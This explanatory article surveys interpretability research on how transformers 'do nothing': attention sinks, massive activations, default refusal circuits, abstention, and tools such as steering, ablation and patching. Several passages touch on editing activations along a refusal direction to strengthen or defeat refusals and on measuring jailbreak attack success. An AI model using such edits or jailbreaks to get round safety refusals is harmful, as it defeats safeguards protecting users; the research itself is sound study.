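# How language models implement doing nothing, and what it means for steering and refusal

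## What doing nothing can mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can "do nothing" in several senses. One of its components can add almost nothing to the computation, an internal mechanism can stay in its default state because no evidence has switched it off, or the model can write a reply that withholds the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of neural networks, have examined all of these and sometimes use the same word for different ones. The differences matter in practice because people who want to strengthen or defeat a model's refusals often edit its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an output.

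### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

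Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most later work uses. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

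where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention layer has made its contribution. Since layers add and do not overwrite, information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it. A component that adds a zero vector leaves everything as it was. An operation that comes close to this, and leaves the residual stream almost unchanged, is a no-op.

An attention layer contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. They are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, multiplying $x_i$ by a different learned matrix for each. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$ (a mask hides later ones) and divides by the square root of the key's length $d$. This gives a score $s_{ij}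 = q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d}$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The head's output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more learned matrix:

$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys determine how a head distributes its attention weight, while values and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. A head can therefore give a token nearly all of its weight and still copy almost nothing from it.

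The feed-forward layer (MLP in the formula, for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix, giving $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Unlike attention weights, its internal values don't have to sum to a fixed total, so it can produce an output near zero more easily than an attention head can.

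Models also normalise the vectors, usually before each layer, rescaling them to a standard size. Interpretability papers often leave this step out of their formulas because, for a fixed input, most of it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. But normalisation affects what counts as a no-op, because the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to. An update that would transform one residual stream may have little effect on another.

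### Why an attention head cannot simply abstain

Suppose a head has four tokens available and none is relevant, so every score is −10. Each exponential is about 0.000045, but softmax divides it by the sum of all four, so each weight is 0.25. Four scores of 0, or of +10, would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head then adds an average of four irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that the model cannot reduce all the weights at once, even when no token is relevant.

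Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, describes this as a missing primitive of softmax attention. One remedy, which Wang traces to a 2023 proposal by Miller, is to add 1 to the softmax denominator. The four weights in the example then total about 0.0002 instead of 1, and the head's output falls almost to zero.

Most standard models have no such term, but they can achieve a similar result. A head's attention weights must sum to one, but its output can still be close to zero. If one token scores 0 and the other three score −10, the first gets 99.99% of the weight, and if its value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output. Trained models commonly use the first token of the text this way, making it an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its content.

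Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a softmax model to use an attention sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and a zero vector everywhere else. The first token carries no content. Any single-layer softmax model that solves this task with a small enough worst-case error must, with high probability, put almost all of its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger.

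The proof is by contradiction. If a substantial share of the weight fell on ordinary tokens, the head could output zero only by shrinking those tokens' values to almost nothing. It would then have nothing to average when the trigger arrived. ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. It can solve the same task with no weight on the first token, so the effect comes from the normalisation of the weights and not from the task. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer shows the pattern at some position.

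### Three senses of doing nothing

The smallest case is a no-op by a single attention head at a single position. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call it an "approximate no-op" when a head puts a high weight on a value vector with a low norm (length). It is approximate because the head still adds a small update. The head isn't necessarily useless, since it can write a large update when the right token appears.

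A default circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour and are active in a given context unless other components suppress them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where components associated with being unable to answer are active for user questions in general and weaken when the question concerns a familiar name. Here, "doing nothing" means that the input has provided no evidence that would turn the circuit off, even though the circuit itself is active.

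Abstention concerns the model's reply. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject, define it as the refusal to answer a query. They include partial abstention, as when a reply professes ignorance and then offers a guess. They list five ways in which a model can express abstention:

- stating that it cannot assist
- disputing the query
- presenting several perspectives without preferring one
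- answering cautiously, with a disclaimer about risk
- declining to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty

A model that ignores the question or answers a different one has, on their account, failed to follow instructions and has not abstained.

The survey also separates three grounds for abstaining. The query may be unanswerable, for instance because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge to answer. Or the query or the reply may conflict with human values, such as safety or privacy. For a query $x$ and a candidate reply $y$, the survey represents these grounds with three scores between 0 and 1: answerability $a(x)$, confidence $c(x,y)$ and alignment with human values $h(x,y)$. A system should abstain fully if any score is 0 and answer fully if all of them are 1. In between, its designer chooses how to combine them. This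 specifies how a system should behave, but leaves open whether a trained model computes anything like these scores, or whether it reaches "I can't answer that" by the same internal path for each ground.

Vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Wang uses "abstention" for a head's ability to put weight on nothing, while the survey uses it for a property of replies. Lindsey and colleagues discuss the "can't answer" components under the heading of default refusal circuits, although the questions involved are harmless and about sport. Some of this confusion goes away if "refusal" means abstention expressed as declining, and "safety refusal" means declining because the request is harmful.

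There are reasons to expect that these phenomena often don't share a mechanism. A refusal is not a no-op, because to begin a reply with "I apologize", a model has to raise the probability of that opening above that of every alternative, which takes updates to the residual stream just as an answer does. Conversely, many heads can be dormant while the model gives a full and helpful answer. A default circuit might produce abstention, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a circuit for any other behaviour could equally fit the definition. Showing that two of these phenomena are connected requires an experiment that changes one and measures the other.

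### Tools for reading and editing activations

**Features.** Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are components of the activations that each correspond to one interpretable concept. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features by approximating an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder similarly approximates the computation of a feed-forward layer, using units of which only a few are active at once. Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features and labelled features by examining texts that activated them. The reconstruction was imperfect, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

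**Difference in means** is a simpler way to find a direction. It averages the model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. If one set contains harmful requests and the other harmless ones, the result is a candidate for the refusal direction, which separates the two kinds of request and affects whether the model refuses. The method captures whatever differs between the sets, so if the harmful prompts are also shorter or more often phrased as commands, some of that difference ends up in the vector.

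**Cosine similarity**, $\cos(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used it to measure how closely individual training examples aligned with the average vector built from them, and found that closer alignment predicted more successful steering.

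**Ablation** means removing or freezing a component to see how the model's behavior changes. Researchers may set the component's activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. They can also delete a single direction $\hat r$ of length 1 from an activation vector $h$, which gives $h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$. Ablation can understate a component's importance because other components sometimes compensate for its loss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

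**Activation patching** replaces activations with those from another run of the model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, activations saved from a run on "The Louvre is in" are inserted while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If "Paris" becomes more likely, the inserted activations carry information about the landmark. Patching from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. These tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back, but corrupting one has no effect.

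**Steering.** Researchers steer a model by adding a steering vector $v$ to its activations while it runs, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model in the opposite direction.

The **attack success rate** is the share of test requests on which a model complies instead of refusing. Researchers typically measure it on harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The rate depends on how they classify replies. A keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot" can count gibberish from a damaged model as compliance. Partial refusals are also hard to classify as yes or no. For example, Lindsey and colleagues show a jailbroken reply that starts to explain how to make a bomb and declines in its next sentence.

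### Changing a behaviour and finding its mechanism

If adding a vector makes a model refuse, the vector can cause refusal, but the model's ordinary refusals may not depend on it. Being able to read a variable from the activations is even weaker evidence, because readable information may have no causal connection to the output, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies a common overstatement in patching studies. Researchers show that changing some components shifts the output, then call those components *the* mechanism. That claim would also require showing that the behaviour fails without them and that no other pathway produces it. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) handles this better by testing sufficiency and dependence separately. It studies models that can answer with or without written-out reasoning, and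 investigates why further training in the mode without reasoning raises accuracy. Steering the original model along a single direction reproduced most of the gain, which established sufficiency. To test whether the gain depends on that direction, the study steered the trained models the opposite way.

An edit can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a direction made of two perpendicular parts. The first part differs between two prompts but has no downstream effect. The second can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts, so it does not normally help distinguish them. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, and the output changes as if the experimenter had found the variable that the model uses. They found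 this illusion in two real tasks, one involving names in a sentence and the other factual recall. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to it than patches inside feed-forward layers.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe an edit that does change what the model computes from. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of a written state but left the text unchanged. The main model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other. The rate was about 2% for random edits of the same dimension, which suggests that the size of the edit alone does not explain the effect.

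They contrasted this with steering vectors built from averaged attention-head outputs, one for changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and one for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention that copied in the correct activations at every remaining layer. But they were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that naturally occurs at that layer between a prompt that demonstrates the task and a scrambled one. When shrunk to natural size, the vectors did almost nothing, and neither did the model's own correct activation when inserted at that layer alone. Vectors of equal size built for other purposes worked about as well as the intended one in Qwen, but not in Llama. The result shows that a vector can control a behaviour reliably without recreating the state in which the model normally produces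 it. It does not establish how common such oversized vectors are, because the experiments covered only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering was effective there.

Barez and colleagues apply the same caution to refusal. A single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may represent refusal across many layers and components, including some not yet identified that affect whether it refuses.

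## Attention heads that put their weight on the first token

Google's open language model Gemma 7B has an attention head in its first layer that responds to apostrophes. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the head's behaviour with four tokens: a start token, "I", an apostrophe and "m". The start token is a special marker that comes before the text and has no content of its own. The head puts its weight on the apostrophe when it is at "m", and on the start token at any position that doesn't directly follow an apostrophe.

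### How the apostrophe head works

The start token gets a score of about 2 from every later position. An apostrophe immediately before the current token gets about 7, and all other tokens score between roughly 0 and −12. Without an apostrophe there, the start token has the highest score. If ten other tokens each scored −5, it would receive 99% of the weight. The apostrophe scores about 5 points higher than the start token, which gives it about $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much weight. The head needs no separate "off" signal because the start token's score stays the same and a relevant token exceeds it.

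Gemma represents word order with rotary positional encodings, which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate fast enough to distinguish the previous token from the one before it. Others rotate so slowly that distance hardly affects them. The apostrophe head uses fast pairs to detect an apostrophe in the previous position and slow ones to favour the start token. One slow pair adds 24.9 to the dot product when the key belongs to the start token and −85.5 when it belongs to any other token. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 16 in Gemma 7B, these contributions are about 1.6 and −5.3. The pair makes only about a quarter turn over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens, so the head can default to the start token at any distance within that range. Barbero and colleagues expect this behaviour to break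 down in much longer texts.

The scores determine where the head attends, but whether it performs a no-op depends on the values. Barbero and colleagues returned to the same head in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) and found that the start token's value had the smallest norm of any token in their example, while the apostrophe's values had the largest. They compare the head to an if-else statement that writes a large update if the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

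A worked example shows how little. Suppose that a sink token has a score of 4 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the sink receives $54.6/63.6$, or about 86% of the weight, and the other nine share the remaining 14%. If the sink's value has a norm of 0.1 and the other values have norms of 1, the norm of the weighted average is at most

$$0.86 \times 0.1 + 0.14 \times 1 \approx 0.23$$

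The output reaches this maximum only if all ten values point the same way. If they were perpendicular to one another, the output's norm would be about 0.10. More than half of the 0.23 comes from the weight on tokens other than the sink, so raising the sink's score to 8 would lower the maximum to about 0.10. But if the sink's value also had a norm of 1, no score could guarantee a small output.

### High attention without a no-op

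Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved the converse. Suppose a sink $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output has a norm of at most $\delta$, and no value has a norm above $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention weight on the first token, that token contributes a vector of length at least $(1-\epsilon)\|v_s\|$ to the head's output, where $v_s$ is the token's value vector. The other tokens can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of that length, where $V_{\max}$ is the maximum length of their value vectors. So when $\epsilon$ is small, the output can be near zero only if $v_s$ is small.

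A sink with a value of ordinary size instead adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a transformer that processes images. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value norms below a fifth of the baseline. In deeper layers, another group had ordinary norms and added a shared update across the image.

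In DINOv2, setting the value of a low-norm sink to zero had little effect on the model's final representations, as expected of a no-op. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value, or blocking attention to it, disrupted those representations. Removing the contribution of a broadcasting sink also affected them. Attention in DINOv2 runs in both directions, unlike in most language models, so we can't infer from these results how common broadcasting is in text, but they do show that an attention map alone can't identify a no-op.

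In language models, the available measurements of values favour the interpretation that these heads are doing nothing. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's values in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, were much smaller on average than those of other tokens. Its keys were also small, but the token still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. Massive activations contribute to this alignment.

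### Earlier observations

Researchers described this behaviour before it had its current name. Barbero and colleagues recount that in 2019 Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention", and Clark and colleagues reported a similar "no-op" in BERT, an earlier transformer. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort modified attention so that heads could suppress their output directly. They wanted to remove the extreme activations that make models harder to compress.

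The term "attention sink" comes from work on streaming by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023). A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and in a long conversation a program can save memory by keeping only the recent ones. According to Ran-Milo's summary, they found that performance collapsed when the program discarded the sink tokens, and that keeping them allowed stable generation far beyond the training length. On the no-op account, performance collapses because, once the first token is gone, softmax has to distribute the head's weight among ordinary tokens, whose values are not small.

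Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between active and dormant heads. They describe a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many tokens in code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. This head switches with the type of text, whereas the apostrophe head can switch from one token to the next. A head is therefore dormant only on particular inputs, so removing one that looks idle on one dataset could damage the model on another.

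### How common sinks are and what produces them

To measure sinks across a whole model, Gu and colleagues first average the attention that each head gives to the first token over a text of $T$ tokens. They then count the heads for which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha_1^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}^{\ell,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\alpha_1^{\ell,h} > \epsilon\right)$$

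Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. The result is the share of heads with a sink, not the share of attention that the sink receives. The paper uses 64-token texts and a threshold of 0.3, and acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

The choice of threshold matters greatly. Llama 3 8B scores 99% at a threshold of 0.3, while Barbero and colleagues report 46% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at a threshold of 0.8. The metric also doesn't account for the value vectors, so it doesn't distinguish a broadcasting head from one that performs a no-op.

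Sinks do not depend on meaningful text. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink. When they repeated a single token instead, the figure fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. Identical tokens have identical hidden states in these models, so every copy looks like the first token and attention spreads over all of them. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, barely changed the figure for Llama 2 7B, which was 92.5% before and 92.9% after. Sinks therefore come mainly from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text.

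Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters excluding embeddings, to find out which pre-training choices produce attention sinks. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. They were weaker with low learning rates and disappeared when the training data was too limited. Batch size had no effect, and sinks formed with every positional encoding tested, and even without one. The table shows some other changes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a default strength of 0.1 in these runs.

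| Change to the model or its training | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | |
| No weight decay | 15.2% | |
| Weight decay of 0.5 | 41.1% | |
| Weight decay of 5 | 0.01% | |
| Random tokens in the first two positions | 2.0% | 14.1%, on the second token |
| Extra key with a value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3%, on the extra key |
| Extra key with a fixed value of norm 20 | 25.9% | 1.5%, on the extra key |
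| Sigmoid attention, not normalised | 0.4% | |
| Sigmoid attention, normalised | 30.2% | |

Very strong weight decay removed sinks only by preventing the model from learning properly. Most of the other changes barely affected the model's prediction error.

In the most direct test of the no-op account in language models, Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra key to attend to, with its value fixed at zero. Nearly three quarters of the heads formed a sink on this key, and none formed one on the first token. They then replaced the zero value with a fixed vector and increased its norm. At a norm of 5, 44% of heads still used the extra key. At 20, almost none did, and the sink returned to the first token, whose value the model can learn to keep small. Heads evidently use a sink as long as attending to it adds almost nothing to the output.

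Sigmoid attention converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, without making the weights sum to one. Sinks almost vanished with sigmoid attention and returned when the weights were normalised again. The effect persisted in models with a billion parameters, where 45.1% of heads had a sink under softmax and 2.5% under unnormalised sigmoid attention. The sigmoid model's prediction error was only slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07 for softmax.

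### The over-mixing argument

The need to place weight somewhere is one of several explanations for why heads put it on the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, groups the explanations under the limits of softmax, circuits that produce extreme activations, learned attention biases and geometric anchoring, and treats them as complementary. Barbero and colleagues argue that models benefit from having so many idle heads because these heads prevent over-mixing.

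Attention adds an average of other positions' vectors to each position's vector. If this happens too often, the vectors become alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls and eventually become a single colour. Residual connections slow the mixing because each position keeps its own vector and adds to it.

Barbero and colleagues distinguish two forms of collapse. In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions approach their average, typically as the number of layers grows. In representational collapse, a text ends in a repeated token, and the vectors at its last two positions become nearly identical as the text before them gets longer. They prove that sufficiently severe rank collapse implies representational collapse, but the reverse does not hold.

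To measure mixing, they consider how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input affects the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers. They derive an upper limit on this sensitivity:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{k \in \mathcal{P}_{i\to j}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the vector at a position in the residual stream, not the value inside a head. The sum runs over every path the change can take from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for that step, plus a term for staying at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change.

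A sink reduces the weights on steps between ordinary tokens, and these reductions multiply along a path. If each of three such steps has a fifth of its former weight, the path contributes 1/125 as much as before. The formula also suggests that larger models and longer texts need stronger sinks, because they have more paths. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and its derivation leaves out that changing a token also changes the attention weights.

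To test this, they gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and replaced the word "greatest" with "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. With the start token in place, the change had a limited effect on the vectors at other positions. Without the start token, the effect was much larger, and attention in the heads they examined spread more evenly over the text. They also asked the model to add increasingly long lists of numbers. The vectors at different positions stayed further apart when the prompt included the start token, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

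Removing the start token can also damage the model. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with the start token always first. When they removed it at test time, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, but the prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token to a similar degree, the Shakespeare experiment compares a working model with a badly damaged one, and the damage may cause some of the extra mixing.

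The special marker itself isn't essential. In models trained without a start token, sinks formed on whatever token came first, in 65% of heads.

Evidence is mixed on whether sinks become more common as models get larger. At the stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Gu and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.3, found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters, but saw a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they tested. The different thresholds may explain part of the disagreement. At 0.3, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 already scores about 92%, which leaves little room for a larger version to score higher.

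Context length, the maximum amount of text a model processes at once, also appears to affect how common sinks are. Barbero and colleagues trained models with different context lengths on the same total amount of data. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and became more common with longer contexts, before levelling off. All the models reached similar prediction errors.

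### Sinks and nearby tokens

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result with larger models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, 42% of heads had a sink when the maximum context was 256 tokens, and 46% did when it was 1,024 or 4,096. This may be compatible with the earlier result, since the effect could level off before 256 tokens in a model of this size.

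A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the over-mixing argument. Sun and colleagues kept the context at 4,096 tokens but ignored the model's prediction errors at the first 1,024 positions during training, so it learned only from predictions with a long text before them. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 10.1. When they ignored the first 2,048 positions, the share fell to 1.2% and perplexity rose to 10.6. If sinks mainly served to limit mixing in long texts, these models should have needed them most.

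Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help a model predict from nearby words. They observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to tokens close to the current one. Such a head can put its spare weight on the first token and so avoid copying from distant text that is irrelevant to the next word. However, the sink metric normally covers only the first 64 tokens, where the altered models received no training signal, so their attention there may not be typical of their attention later in a text.

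This account is compatible with no-ops. The apostrophe head is itself a short-range head, which attends to the previous token and otherwise writes very little. But the account also suggests that a sink can reduce a head's update without eliminating it. If a head puts 60% of its weight on a sink with a near-zero value and 40% on nearby tokens, it writes an update at 40% of full strength. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that most sinks disappear when each head has a gate that can scale its output directly.

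### What the necessity proof covers

Ran-Milo's proof that sinks are necessary covers only tasks like the trigger task described earlier, in which a model must write zero at every position without a trigger. The proof is therefore consistent with models predicting text equally well with few sinks.

Ran-Milo also trained small models on this task, using 16-token sequences. One-layer softmax models put nearly all of their attention on the first token at every position without a trigger, while models with ReLU attention put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, some heads had strong sinks but at least one had none. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a weaker guarantee for deeper models. The language models that Sun and colleagues trained with few sinks do not contradict the theorem either, and the theorem does not show that ordinary text prediction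 requires the exact zeros that this task requires.

Based on the proof, Ran-Milo warns that when a head needs a reliable zero, penalising attention to the first token without changing softmax may weaken the no-op or cause the model to form a sink elsewhere. Gu and colleagues saw sinks move in small models, where the sink shifted to the second token when the first two tokens in training were random.

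*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) states that every head needs a sink, which is more than the theorem shows. Its survey of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B does suggest that the first token may not be the only place for spare attention. Twelve known operations, such as attending to the previous token, accounted for 82.7% of the attention outside the sinks. The other 17.3% went to function tokens at least 65 positions back. The paper interprets these tokens as anchors, which fill out the softmax sum without supplying content that the current position needs. This is plausible, but the category consists of whatever the twelve operations didn't explain, and its share of attention alone doesn't establish what these tokens do.

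Some researchers now use the sink to ablate heads. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) ablates a head by allowing it to attend only to the first token and the current one. In the models tested, these two tokens already received between 64% and 80% of the attention from the last position of the prompt, averaged over all heads, so the edit keeps much of the usual attention pattern. The head can no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt, but it can still copy the current token's value into the residual stream, so the edit does not guarantee a no-op.

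## How very large activations make the first token attract attention

The first token attracts attention in almost any text, whatever word it is, so its key must be nearly the same every time. In many models, this consistency comes from massive activations, which are values in a few dimensions of one token's vector that are far larger than the rest. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that these activations hardly vary from text to text, always occupy the same dimensions, and appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops.

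### From the causal mask to a constant key

The process starts with the causal mask, which hides later tokens, so the first position can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore always 1, and the first attention layer multiplies its vector by fixed matrices. Every other position receives an average of several vectors, which is shorter than the vectors themselves when they point in different directions.

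Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the difference with a simple model. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and that two different ones have an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$. With attention weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i p_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

At the first position the sum of squared weights is 1, so the length is 1. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.36 and a later position attends equally to ten tokens, the squared length is 0.424, so the length is about 0.65. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output of the first attention layer had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the position 64 tokens later.

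Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 causal test by Siquan Li and colleagues, who created a sink in the middle of a text by preventing a token there from attending to anything before it. Increasing the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but simply lengthening its vector did not.

An early feed-forward layer then amplifies the difference. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced the large values to the feed-forward part of the second layer. Later layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those dimensions, so the large values persist in the residual stream. A layer near the end cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

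Llama's feed-forward layers can amplify so strongly because they multiply two functions of the same input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}h\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones close to zero. Where it leaves its input almost unchanged, the output grows with the square of the input. Sun and colleagues found that each affected dimension $k$ of the output is roughly $\lambda_k (s^\top h)^2$, with nearly the same direction $s$ for all of them. A token whose vector extends ten times as far along $s$ therefore gets an output about 100 times as large in those dimensions. The shared direction also explains why the large values appear together and in fixed proportions.

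In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but tokens rarely did so in other positions. Delimiters are the main exception. In early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Llama then applies RMSNorm, which rescales a vector $h$ of $d$ entries to $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$, apart from a learned weight for each dimension. If a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000 and the others are 1 or −1, normalisation reduces the large entry to about 63.9 and the others to about 0.06 in size. A second token with the same large entry would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the first, even if all its small entries were different. The two normalised vectors are therefore almost identical and contain little information about which word each token represents.

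The normalised vector is nearly constant, so the key that each head computes from it is too. Sun and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. A head needs enough dimensions to keep the two kinds of key apart. When they trained 7-billion-parameter models with 8 dimensions per head, 4% of heads had a sink, compared with 46% at the usual 128. Each head also computes the first position's value from this vector, so it can learn to make that value small in every text, as a no-op requires.

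Beyond a certain point, increasing the size of the massive activation has little further effect on attention. Raising the entry of 1,000 in the example to 2,000 changes its normalised value only from 63.9 to 64.0. In training runs without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34%. Size does matter when editing the vector before normalisation, for example by adding a steering vector.

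### The circuit in GPT-2

Researchers have traced a complete version of this process in the smallest GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Unlike Llama, GPT-2 adds a learned vector $p_j$ to the token at each position $j$ and a constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to the queries in every head.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start from the attention score. With $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$, the dot product of query and key includes the term

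$$\Delta_j = b_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

This term depends on the token being attended to, not on the token attending to it. If $\Delta_1$ is large, every later position attends more to the first token, regardless of its own query.

They attribute the large $\Delta_1$ to the first position vector after the first feed-forward layer has processed it, $p_1 + \mathrm{MLP}_1(p_1)$. Three entries of this vector, in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, lie more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most heads, $b_Q^\top W_K$ is also unusually large in those dimensions, so the products add up to a large score. The expression is approximate because it omits the first layer's attention and normalisation. Its median cosine similarity with the position vector's actual contribution, which includes both, was 0.76.

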